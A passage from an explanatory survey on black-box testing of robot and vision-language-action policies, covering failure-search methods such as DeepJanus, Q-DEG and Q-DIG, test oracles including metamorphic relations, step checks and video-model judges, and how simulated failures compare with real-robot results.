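Some searches start from recorded failures and change them slightly, so they can easily rediscover those failures. On the road-following task, ranking fresh candidates found 12.2 new failures in 50, while two searches that started from known failures found 3.8 and 4.7. These counts can overstate how many different failures were found, because a test counts as new if any of its numbers differs from the recorded one at the fourth decimal place. Xu and colleagues therefore also had to group the failures by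 what happened during the run.

Old results can also make a surrogate's predictions wrong. The training records covered the systems' whole learning period, and some failures disappeared as the systems improved. When Xu and colleagues reran recorded parking scenes with the finished system, about three in five of the recorded failures became successes. Anyone testing a robot that receives regular updates has the same problem and should rerun at least some old failures before training a surrogate on them.

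*DreamTest* also needs thousands of recorded runs with the observations and actions at each step, which the builder usually has but an outside tester doesn't. Kanwal and colleagues' surrogate is a more realistic choice for an outside tester because it starts with no data and learns from at most 200 scenes.

### Searching for the edge

A list of failures doesn't show how far the robot was from succeeding. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a program that searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. For the bowl arm, one pair might be a plate 14 centimetres to the left, where the arm succeeds, and one at 15 centimetres, where it fails. Many such pairs trace the frontier between success and failure.

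One system that DeepJanus tested was a simulated car that had learned to stay in its lane. DeepJanus starts with two nearly identical roads on which the car does well, and bends them a little at a time. For each road, it computes half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. The result is positive if the car stayed in the lane and negative if it left.

DeepJanus then multiplies the two roads' results and tries to make the product smaller. If the car had 0.5 metres to spare on one road and 0.2 on the other, the product is 0.10. If DeepJanus bends the second road until the car leaves the lane by 0.3 metres, the product becomes negative, and the two roads lie on opposite sides of the frontier. If the car leaves the lane on both roads, the product is positive again, so DeepJanus gains nothing by moving both roads beyond the frontier. A second score rewards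 pairs that contain two similar roads and differ from the pairs already found.

Riccio and Tonella ran this search on a well-trained car and a poorly trained one. They compared the roads where each car failed with American highway guidelines, which set a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed. For the poorly trained car, 56 of the 229 roads met this minimum, compared with only one of 142 for the well-trained car, and that road exceeded it by 0.4 feet.

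This is more useful than a count of failures because the tester can see what it takes to make the robot fail. But the method needs a measure of how close a run came to failing. For the bowl arm, an outsider could measure how far the bowl lands from the middle of the plate. A real arm can succeed on one run and fail on the next in the same scene, so its frontier is a band of scenes, and the tester has to run each scene more than once.

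### Collecting different failures

A search for the worst failure tends to find many versions of the same failure. A *quality-diversity search* divides the possible results into cells and looks for a strong example in each. In a failure search, a strong example is usually one where the robot fails often.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues published a method of this kind, called Q-DEG, in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (October 2026). Q-DEG varies 25 numbers in simulated LIBERO scenes and keeps the instruction the same. Six of the numbers set the camera's position and angle, three set the lamp's position, six set the colours of the background and reflections, and ten set the positions of the objects on the table.

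The search keeps track of a region of promising values for the 25 numbers and draws eight scenes from it at a time. The policy attempts each scene four times. A scene scores 0.75 if the policy fails three times, but 0 if it fails all four, because the scene might be impossible. The program then places the scene in one of 10,000 cells. Q-DEG chooses the cell using the policy's *activations*, the numbers its network computes internally, so the method is not fully black-box.

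The reward for a scene is its score minus a threshold for its cell. Each threshold starts at 0. When a scene scores above its cell's threshold, the threshold rises by a tenth of the difference. If the first scene in a cell scores 0.75, it earns 0.75, and the threshold rises to 0.075. A second scene with the same score earns 0.675, and a fifth earns 0.49, slightly less than a scene in an untouched cell where the policy fails half its runs. The cloud then shifts toward scenes with higher rewards, so the search gradually moves away from failures it has already found.

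Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with three other methods, each with 3,200 rollouts across 800 scenes. Random search drew scenes close to the ordinary ones. Uniform search drew from the whole permitted range. Failure-only search moved its cloud the same way as Q-DEG but had no reward for variety. The researchers counted scenes in which the policy failed at least once and succeeded at least once.

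Uniform search produced almost none of these scenes for the weaker policies. It found none for π0-FAST (a variant of π0), 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5, mostly because the policies failed all four attempts. Random search found few failures in the two stronger policies, and its scenes looked alike. Failure-only search found about as many usable scenes as Q-DEG for the two weaker policies, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. For π0.5, Q-DEG found the most, perhaps because a varied collection gives the search more starting points.

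Four attempts per scene leave a lot to chance. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time in some scene, it will still fail at least once in four attempts 19% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' own follow-up runs show the effect. They set aside a fifth of each method's scenes and ran the original policies on them again, with these success rates in percent:

| Policy | Ordinary scenes | Scenes from random search | Scenes from failure-only search | Scenes from Q-DEG |
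|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 54.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |
| π0.5 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 55.0 | 38.0 |

Every scene in the last three columns had at least one failure in its first four runs, so no policy had succeeded in more than 75% of those runs. Yet π0.5 succeeded in 77.4% of the new runs on random search's scenes, so many of the original failures there were probably bad luck. Q-DEG's scenes for π0.5 were truly difficult, with only 38.0% success. For π0-FAST, however, Q-DEG's scenes were easier than either baseline's. Q-DEG's advantage therefore depends on the policy and is clearer for variety than for difficulty.

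### The same idea for instructions

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, describes Q-DIG, a method that searches for instructions that make a robot fail. Its cells are eight styles of wording, including slang, rare words, needless adverbs and step-by-step directions. A model that reads both images and text takes an earlier instruction and a picture of the scene, and rewrites the instruction in a chosen style. Another language model classifies the result by the style it actually has. The robot then tries the instruction, which enters the collection if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the instruction already there.

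Each instruction's score is p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate on it. An instruction that works half the time gets the maximum score, 0.25. One that works one time in ten scores 0.09, and one that never works scores 0. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score to avoid instructions so strange that they no longer describe the task. In one example, a robot can follow "push coke can" but misses the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

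The researchers compared Q-DIG with simple rephrasing and with the earlier method by Karnik and colleagues, which feeds instructions the robot failed to carry out back to a language model but has no cells for style. Q-DIG's instructions were the most varied, and participants in a user study found them more natural. They were also the farthest in meaning from the original instructions. The researchers count this as a strength, but it could equally mean that some describe a slightly different task. Q-DIG needs only the instruction, a picture of the scene and whether the robot succeeded, so unlike Q-DEG it works as a black-box test.

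### Which old example should the search change?

Quality-diversity searches often make new examples by changing old ones, known as *parents*. Q-DIG picks a filled cell and rewrites its instruction. When Q-DEG stops making progress, it picks a filled cell and restarts from that cell's scene with the most failures. Choosing the most promising parents more often may not help.

In *From Admission to Retention* (November 2026), Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot. The search collected many ways for the robot to move to different places. They compared choosing all parents equally often with favouring higher-scoring ones. Making the best parent about seven times as likely to be chosen as the worst gave the same results as equal chances. Making it about 22,000 times as likely lowered the overall score by 44% with a collection of 1,024 examples and by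 64% with 4,096. The best example was still about as good, but the collection covered far fewer kinds of behaviour.

They also looked for signs that a parent's offspring would stay in the collection for a long time. Parents with a long chain of ancestors were more likely to have lasting offspring, but favouring them didn't improve the search either. The experiments used standard movement tasks and didn't search for robot failures, so they don't refute the gains from Kanwal and colleagues' surrogate, which chooses which new scene to run, not which old scene to change. Giving every old scene an equal chance of being changed is a reasonable default until someone shows otherwise in a search for failures.

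### Scenes that nobody could solve

Impossible scenes are a bigger problem for an automated search than for a fixed list of tests, because the search is rewarded for finding failures. If the tester's limits mistakenly allow the bowl to be placed out of the arm's reach, the robot will always fail there. A surrogate will soon predict those failures, and the search will keep choosing similar scenes.

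A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a search works well. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports failures in 92.3% of 1,200 tests on three policies. Its program starts with random scenes from an existing tool, VLATest, and keeps those least like the policy's training data. It measures that similarity using the training data and the policy's internal numbers, so a tester without access to both could not run it.

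The 92.3% is less impressive when compared with the baseline. On the two policies that both programs could test, VLATest's random scenes caused failures 83.6% of the time, compared with 90.4% for *VLAMotor*, so the selection added less than seven points. It improved variety more, raising the share of the workspace covered from 63.8% to 82.7%.

Impossible scenes don't seem to explain most of these failures. After Liao and colleagues trained the policies further on corrected versions of failed runs, the policies succeeded in 683 of 1,200 new simulated scenes. The original policies were probably poor at these tasks. If so, almost any set of scenes would have exposed failures, and a tester would learn more by looking for what the few successes had in common.

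A search can keep out impossible scenes in several ways, each with a drawback. The simplest is to set limits in advance, as DeepJanus does by rejecting roads that cross themselves. Q-DEG goes further and repairs scenes. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, but a new scene puts them far apart, a program makes the smallest change that brings them together again. Q-DEG then subtracts a penalty from the scene's reward, so the search learns to propose fewer broken scenes. The repair keeps the instruction true, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot can see or reach the bowl.

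Q-DEG's other safeguard is to give no credit to scenes in which all four runs fail. This excludes impossible scenes, but it can also exclude possible ones that the policy finds difficult. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time in a scene, all four runs will fail in about two cases out of three, and the search will discard a serious weakness. It will also discard every possible scene in which the policy always fails. The rule made sense for Zhao and colleagues, who wanted successful runs for further training. A tester who wants to find the worst failures should set aside the scenes with four failures and use another method to check whether they are possible.

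A different policy can try the scenes, as Ide and colleagues did with VLA-JEPA. A person could operate the arm remotely to try the scenes where every policy fails.

A failing test can be unrealistic even when it closely resembles a passing one. Riccio and Tonella paired each failure with a similar success partly to keep the failures realistic. But their well-trained car stayed in its lane on some unrealistically sharp bends, so the failures on slightly harder roads were unrealistic too. They found this by checking the roads against the highway guidelines. For another system, which reads handwritten digits, they had people check the failures. People correctly read 69 of 90 digits that a well-trained version had misread, and 82 of 90 that a poorly trained version had misread. Robot testers rarely have written guidelines for how a kitchen table may look, so they will often need people to judge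 a sample of the scenes.

### What counts as a different failure?

The results of a search that rewards variety depend on how it measures variety. Suppose it compares camera pictures, and the bowl arm fails whenever the tablecloth is dark. The search could collect failures with navy, brown and black tablecloths and report them as three different failures, even though they have the same cause.

Counting where failures happen has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how the robot failed. Kanwal and colleagues' desk measure treats two failures in the same place as the same, even if the robot dropped the spoon in one and closed its gripper on empty air in the other. Wu and colleagues saw a related problem with simulated warehouse workers. The written scenes became more varied, but the workers' movements often did not.

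To compare failures, Xu and colleagues recorded the parking car's path, the height of the humanoid's torso and the road-following car's distance from the centre, then grouped similar recordings. An outsider could do the same with a robot arm by tracking the gripper and the object on video. The number of kinds of failure depends on the number of groups, so Xu and colleagues repeated the grouping with every number from 2 to 40. *DreamTest* covered the most groups almost every time.

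Q-DEG guides its search with cells determined by the policy's activations, but Zhao and colleagues evaluate the search by using DINOv2, a public image network, to measure how different the final scenes look. This is a fairer test than evaluating a search by the measure it tried to maximise. A black-box version of Q-DEG could use DINOv2 or a similar network to determine the cells, though they didn't try this.

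None of these measures gives the number of causes behind the failures, but testers can use the groups to choose which failures to investigate by hand. If a search returns 131 failures in nine groups, the tester can take one failure from each group and change one feature of the test at a time until the failure disappears.

### The limits of the search space

A search can change only the parameters it is given, however good its surrogate or its measure of variety. Kanwal and colleagues' program can change the object, its position and its orientation, but it may never find a failure caused by glare, because the lamp never moves. DeepJanus drives its car on plain asphalt in clear weather, so it will never find a failure in fog.

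Q-DEG could find the bowl arm's problem with glare, because the search moves both the lamp and the objects. It might do so faster than a person, especially if the failure also requires a particular camera angle. But Q-DEG never removes an object from the table or changes the instruction, so it would miss that the arm puts the bowl down in the usual place when there is no plate, and that the arm ignores a request to use the napkin.

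In the bowl session, the tester removed the plate because the arm had kept going when it apparently couldn't detect the plate. A search that records only success or failure would have discarded this clue from the arm's movement. Once someone has noticed the clue, they can easily add "plate present or absent" to the parameters, and the search can then look for the lamps, camera angles and starting poses that make the fault worse.

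## How does a tester recognise wrong behaviour without a full specification?

The simplest test oracle for the bowl arm checks only the final state, which is whether the bowl is on the plate when the run ends. Most simulated benchmarks work this way because the simulator tracks the position of every object. But if the arm knocks over a glass beside the plate and still puts the bowl on the plate, the run passes. When a run fails, the check doesn't show whether the arm never gripped the bowl or dropped it halfway.

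Deciding whether a system's behaviour was correct is known as the *test oracle problem*. Checking only the final state often gives the wrong answer. *SafeCasa* (2026) describes robots that drop an object and are counted as successful because it happens to land in the target area. In *RoboPRO* (2026), a robot knocks down a bottle while carrying something else. Clutter raised the rate of collisions with objects in that study from 0.03 to as much as 0.37. *SafeManip* (2026) found that 29% to 42% of rollouts on one household benchmark broke at least one safety rule, depending on the policy, including some rollouts that completed the task. In *SafeStage* (2026), about 70% of successful rollouts were unsafe, though a benchmark built to study safety probably has more hazards than an ordinary kitchen.

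A few general rules would detect the problem with the glass. *PACT* (2026) applies the same three rules to every task: the gripper must not poke objects, objects must not fall, and nothing may tilt more than 60 degrees unless the gripper is touching it. These rules need no task specification, but they cover only the kinds of harm that somebody listed. The tilt rule would also fail a robot that had correctly laid a bottle on its side and let go of it.

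Exploration makes wrong behaviour harder to recognise. When the tester took the plate away, nobody had specified whether the arm should stop, keep hold of the bowl or put it down somewhere safe. The tester noticed something wrong only by watching the arm withdraw as though the job were done, and nobody can watch thousands of rollouts that closely.

### Comparing runs that should be related

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers should be related. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that marks suspicious patches in a medical scan. It may be impossible to tell whether the program found them all. But if a tester attaches an unrelated piece of image to the scan, the program should still find every patch it found before. This expectation is a *metamorphic relation*,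 and metamorphic testing looks for pairs of runs that break one.

For VLAs, Valle and colleagues compare the paths that the robot's gripper takes. They describe two patterns, with five relations between them:

| Pattern | Change to the scenario | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Replace the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick" | About the same |
| Consistency | Add an object away from the target | About the same |
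| Consistency | Make the light slightly brighter or dimmer | About the same |
| Variation | Negate the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") | Clearly different, or no movement |
| Variation | Move the target object | Different, roughly in proportion to the move |

They measure the difference between two paths by the *Fréchet distance*. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let them both finish.

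When the target moves, the relation is

α × (distance moved) ≤ change in path ≤ β × (distance moved).

Suppose the tester applies this relation by sliding the plate 15 centimetres to the left, with α = 0.5 and β = 1.5. The arm's path should then change by 7.5 to 22.5 centimetres. In the bowl session, the arm went back to the plate's old position, so its path would hardly have changed and the run would have violated the relation. A similar relation would work for the missing plate, because the tester can expect the arm to do something different without knowing what it should do.

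Valle and colleagues tested five VLAs on two simulated robots and four tasks: picking an object up, moving it near another, putting it on another and putting it in another. They started from 1,864 runs that had passed the final-state check and applied all five relations to each, which gave 9,320 pairs of runs. They used three limits for how much a path may differ, and ran the final-state check on the changed scenarios too:

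| Limit | Broke a relation only | Failed the final-state check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 20 cm | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

The number of broken relations is weak evidence about the robots, because the limits were set at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the measured distances. Such limits make roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs break a consistency relation, however good the robots are. Over all five relations, the actual shares were 77%, 48% and 25%.

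At the 20-centimetre limit, the final-state check showed that the robot failed its task in 56% of the pairs that broke a relation and in 37% of those that didn't. A broken relation is therefore a fairly weak warning sign of task failure.

Some violations may be false alarms, since an arm that takes a slightly wider path around a new mug may be behaving sensibly. The study calls violations only "potential faults" and gives no false-alarm rate. Two experts watched a sample of 192 failures, half of them from broken relations, and described needless detours, jerky motion and collisions that the final-state check had missed. But they were asked to explain what had gone wrong in each failure, so their answers can't show how often a violation was a false alarm.

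*AutoMT* (2025), a study of driving systems, asked people whether they saw a violation. They saw none in about a third of the cases that a metamorphic relation had flagged, and the relations missed about 39% of the violations that people did see. The people agreed only modestly with one another, so some of these mismatches may be their errors.

A tester can reduce false alarms by first repeating the unchanged scenario to see how much the results vary. If 20 identical rollouts differ from each other by up to 12 centimetres, a 10-centimetre limit on deviation is too strict. The right limit also depends on the robot's task. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) ignores small deviations and leaves domain experts to decide how much variation is acceptable.

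Even the strictest limit missed 640 failed tasks. If the arm drops the bowl halfway but completes the motion with an empty gripper, its path is the same. The Fréchet distance also ignores speed, so an arm that swings dangerously fast along the usual path passes. If the arm knocks the glass over in both runs, the two paths match and the relation holds.

### Checking each step of the task

A tester can also improve on the final-state check by writing a check for every step. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that automates this. Given the instruction "store the bottle of water in the fridge", MANGO produces four checks. The robot must open the fridge and pick up the bottle, in either order, then place the bottle inside, then close the fridge. Each check tests a condition that can be read from the simulator, such as whether the fridge door is open.

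MANGO first builds a library of basic actions, such as "pick up" and "place", from sample instructions. It then writes a check for each action, using functions that the simulator provides. For a new instruction, it selects the actions, puts them in order and fills in the objects. At each stage, one AI model writes a draft, others review it, and another accepts it or returns it for changes.

Review makes a large difference. On ten long LIBERO tasks, 79% of MANGO's finished oracles ran in the simulator, compared with 11% when a single model wrote each stage without review. On 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot, the figures were 93% and 1%.

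The researchers then compared the working oracles with the benchmarks' human-written final-state checks. The two agreed on 91% of 2,814 runs, and the researchers inspected the 263 disagreements by hand. In one, the robot left a bottle outside a cabinet, and the closing door pushed it in. The final-state check passed the run, but MANGO's oracle failed it because the robot had never placed the bottle inside. In 85 other disagreements, MANGO was wrong because it had filled in a function's parameters incorrectly.

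In 97 runs, MANGO's oracle reported success but the final-state check reported failure. About half of these runs came from a single task, in which the object sometimes bounced out of its container after the robot had placed it there. The researchers attribute this to the simulator's physics and count the task as done. That seems too lenient as a general rule, since a real bowl can also roll off a plate after the arm lets go. A tester should keep the final-state check and use the step checks alongside it.

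The step checks are most useful for finding where a run went wrong. The researchers watched 336 failed runs and noted the first step that failed in each. MANGO identified the same step in 78% of them, including all 96 LIBERO runs. Before the researchers corrected two of the simulators' functions, the figure was 50%. One of those functions measured an object's height from the floor, so it counted objects resting on the table as lifted.

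MANGO doesn't need access to the policy, but it needs the position of every object, which a tester with a real arm would have to get from cameras. It also checks only what the instruction implies. "Put the bowl on the plate" doesn't mention the glass, so MANGO has no basis for a check on it. If the plate is missing, the last step fails whatever the arm does, so a tester can't tell from the result whether the arm responded sensibly.

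### Asking a model to watch the video

A vision-language model can judge a recorded run from the instruction and the pictures alone. Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,032 videos of simulated arms, half of them successes and half failures. A judgement cost about three cents and took about seven seconds. Their precision and recall figures imply these pass rates, in percent:

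| Task | Successes GPT passed | Failures GPT passed | Successes Gemini passed | Failures Gemini passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 25 | 5 | 73 | 57 |
| Pick up | 54 | 16 | 84 | 54 |
| Put in | 74 | 2 | 65 | 18 |
| Put on | 75 | 3 | 87 | 42 |

GPT-4.1 was a strict judge, while Gemini was lenient and passed more than half of the failures on two of the four tasks. Four open models did even worse, passing every video in a small trial.

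The models used as judges often passed runs in which the arm almost finished the task or handled the wrong object. In one, the arm was told to put the Pepsi in the basket but put in a Coca-Cola can. When asked to grade quality as high, medium or low, the models overlooked shaky grips, slight collisions and other problems in the middle of a run. The best combination of model and task got only 48% of the grades right. The models' confidence was little help in spotting mistakes, because Gemini was almost completely certain of nearly every verdict, right or wrong.

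Both models date from 2025. Newer ones do better, but the improvement is less than a tester would want. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them with real robots. It scored the judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 0.77. The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object moved. When the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole, they did little better than guessing, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks.

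Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the judges tended to report success when the pictures were unclear. Longer reasoning didn't fix this, but cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best judge's score by about two points. The panel didn't include GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation, so the best current judges may be better.

Training a judge on robot videos may not make it better at assessing robots that were not in the training data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new runs of a robot model that was in the training data. On robots and laboratories outside that data, the trained judge separated successes from failures no better than the model Chen had started from. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialised judges with their original models, and all five had become worse. A tester should therefore check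 a judge on recordings of the robot under test, even if the judge has a high published score.

### How a judge's mistakes distort the count

Let θ be the robot's true success rate, q₁ the share of successes that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of failures that it fails. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, the judge will on average report a success rate of

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

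*OSCAR* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 100 real robot videos that people had already labelled as successes or failures. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 78 videos, correctly identifying 66% of the successes and 90% of the failures.

Suppose the bowl arm succeeds in 180 of 200 rollouts and this judge scores them:

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 119 | 61 | 180 |
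| Real failures | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 79 | 200 |

The arm fails 10% of the time, but the judge reports a failure rate of almost 40%, and 61 of the 79 failures it reports are false alarms. The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between policies. If a second policy succeeds 80% of the time, the judge will report a success rate of 54.8% for that policy and 60.4% for the first, whose true rate is 90%, so a gap of ten points becomes 5.6.

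A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here that gives (0.604 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.66 − 1) = 0.90, the true rate. But the 66% comes from only 50 successful videos, so the real figure could easily be 73%, in which case the same calculation would give 80%. If the real figure were 60%, the result would be slightly more than 100%, which is impossible.

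The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors in every scenario, which is unlikely to hold during exploration. When the tester dims the lamp, the video gets darker too. If the judge then misses more successes, the tester will conclude that dim light makes the arm fail. An automated search that relies on such a judge could use its whole test budget on scenes where the judge fails rather than the robot. The tester can guard against this by having a person label a few dozen runs under each kind of perturbation.

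A strict judge is usually better for finding unknown failures. The tester can watch all 79 runs that the judge marked as failures and find 18 of the 20 real failures. If the judge passed 54% of real failures, as Gemini did on the picking task, about 11 of the 20 would be among the passed runs, which the tester would not watch.

### Comparing the robot with a challenger

In *differential testing*, a tester gives the same input to two programs that should do the same job and looks for differences in their behaviour. This needs no specification, but a tester seldom has a second robot policy of similar quality. Delta, the tool from *Learning from the Test*, trains one on recordings of the policy under test.

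Delta first searches for two hours for scenarios in which the policy crashes, and records everything that happens. It then trains a second policy, the *challenger*, on these recordings alone. The challenger can do better than the original in places by combining the good parts of different runs. Delta then starts both policies from the same situation and compares their total reward, the score that the original policy learned to maximise. It reports an issue whenever the challenger scores higher.

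Delta is a black-box method, but it needs the action, the reward and the full state of the environment at every step. Because it assumes determinism, it compares only one run of each policy from each starting point.

Delta found an average of 2,518 issues per task in five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and making a one-legged robot hop. This figure overstates the variety of faults, because any difference in reward, however small, counts as an issue, and many issues are alike. In a task where a weak car has to climb a hill, the researchers sorted the car's behaviour in 3,752 issues into three or four patterns.

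The issues seem to reflect real weaknesses. After the researchers retrained each policy on the challenger's better runs, a new search found fewer crashes in all five tasks. For a swinging two-part pendulum, failures fell from 1,184 to 265.

When the surroundings are partly random, the researchers run each policy five times and report an issue only if the challenger's rewards are significantly higher. With random wind acting on the hopping robot, this version found 88 issues, compared with 32 for the best of the other search methods. Some of these are probably chance results, because the test would flag nearly 50 of 1,000 starting points even if Delta compared two equally good policies.

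Delta reflects only what the reward function measures. If the reward for the bowl arm depends on how quickly the bowl reaches the plate, a challenger that gets the bowl there sooner by knocking over the glass will count as better. An outsider testing a VLA usually has no reward function for it, so they have to write one, which means deciding which behaviour is good.

The challenger may also share the original policy's faults. If the recordings cover too little, it may never learn to do better, and the researchers describe their count as a lower bound for this kind of reason. In the bowl session, the arm put the bowl down in the same empty spot every time the plate was missing, so a challenger trained on those recordings would have no example of the arm stopping.

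## Do failures found in simulation happen on real robots?

Most of the searches and oracles described so far ran in simulators, mainly because real rollouts take so long. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenVLA in which 2,500 real rollouts took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, running the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus on a real arm would take about 400 hours per policy. Simulated tests are also safer and easier to repeat.

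A tester who relies on a simulator may see false alarms, which are failures that happen only in the simulator, and may miss failures that happen only on the real robot. In the bowl session, glare from a lamp made the arm miss the plate. A simulator that draws the bench without reflections would show the arm succeeding at every lamp position. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the robot.

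### Counting both errors

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, did measure it, on a small rover that a neural network steers along a track using camera images. A search program added patches of noise to the images to make the rover leave the track. It used the network's internals to place the patches, so it was not a black-box search, but an outside tester could make the same comparison between simulation and reality. They ran 60 of these perturbations twice each in simulation and compared every simulated run with the result on the real rover:

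| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Of the failures found in simulation, 95% also happened on the real rover, but the simulator missed a third of the real rover's failures. When the simulated rover stayed on the track, the real one left it 47% of the time.

Both percentages depend on the choice of perturbations. The search looked for harmful ones, and 72% of those in the comparison made the real rover fail. If only 5% had made it fail and the simulator's error rates had stayed the same, about 70% of the failures in simulation would not have happened on the real rover. The track may also explain some of the failures that the simulator missed. The real track was U-shaped, with tighter turns than the large simulated oval, so the rover had less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues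 also suspect friction, lighting and sensor noise. Chur and colleagues list friction and sensor noise too, along with materials that bend or squash.

People who work with robots every day are sometimes more confident. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports interviews with engineers who used Surrealist, a tool that searches for failures in simulation. Surrealist had shown every failure that one engineer could recall. But engineers can recall only the failures they noticed, and some of those interviewed worried that real obstacles are less uniform than the boxes and cylinders in the tests.

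### When the simulator throws the can

Some false alarms come from errors in the simulated physics. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a robot put a can in a basket and let go. Within 4 milliseconds the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

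The cause was PhysX, the program that simulated the objects' motion. It wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about two centimetres, then removed the whole overlap in a single step. A policy called LingBot-VA failed 44 times on five tasks with thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures included a jump like this.

The jumps caused only some of the 40 failures. Zhou and colleagues replayed the runs with the same robot movements but made the simulator separate the objects more slowly, and 21 of the 40 became successes. The error also sometimes helped the robot, because a can that flies up may land back in the basket. Of 19 successes that included a jump, 10 became failures in the replay. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on these tasks with the collision calculation repaired, up from 89. The repair made almost no difference on 39 other tasks.

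As with impossible scenes, an automated search would probably keep returning to thin-walled containers. A tester can guard against this by running a script that is given every object's exact position. The benchmark has such a script, and 16 of the script's 22 failures in the can task included a jump. If both the script and the policy fail, the tester should suspect the scene or the simulator.

Zhou and colleagues also built a tool that flags any object that starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's push could make it move. The tool needs access to the simulator but not to the policy, so it suits black-box testing. On two other benchmarks, however, fewer than a third of the cases it flagged were real errors, so a person still has to check them.

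### A simulator made from video

A physics simulator needs a three-dimensional model of every object, and cloth, liquids and people are hard to model. A learned simulator instead uses a world model, like *DreamTest*'s, to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team built one by training Veo 2, a text-to-video model, further on robot recordings. Given the current camera image and a list of planned arm positions, it generates the images that should follow.

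The robot has two arms and four cameras. To keep the four views consistent, the team joined them into one large picture and had Veo draw them together. To test the robot with an object it had never handled, such as a pink brush, they followed these steps:

1. An image editor adds the brush to a photograph from the overhead camera, following a written description.
2. A second version of Veo draws the matching views from the other three cameras.
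3. The policy receives all four pictures and the instruction to put the brush in the bowl, and outputs its next movements.
4. The simulator draws what the cameras would see during those movements. The policy receives the new pictures, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until 8 seconds of video are complete.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The procedure uses only the policy's inputs and outputs, so an outsider with a similar simulator could follow it. The team checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA on five tasks. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately in ordinary scenes.

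The team then took the version that did best in ordinary scenes and compared four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The real results were close to these predictions, with a rank-violation score of 0.06 (where 0 is perfect) and a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. With only four points, though, unrelated numbers would show a correlation of at least 0.86 about one time in 14.

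The videos also showed the arm reaching for a banana when the instruction named the brush. A success rate alone would not have revealed this tendency to reach for familiar objects, which a tester could investigate further with other pairs of familiar and unfamiliar objects.

### Finding dangerous behaviour in video

The team also used the simulator for tests that would be dangerous on a real robot. They generated scenes with a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and used a language model to select those where the danger depends on both the picture and the request. For example, "Pick up the bottle" could be dangerous if there are several bottles and one is unsafe to handle. They left out obviously harmful requests because a filter could reject those without running the robot.

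In one video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot was supposed to close a laptop and did so without removing a pair of scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

This is good evidence that the simulator can find real dangers that nobody has seen on the robot. But the team doesn't report how many other videos showed dangers that didn't happen on the real robot, so a tester can't estimate the share of false alarms. The videos also can't show how many dangers the simulator missed.

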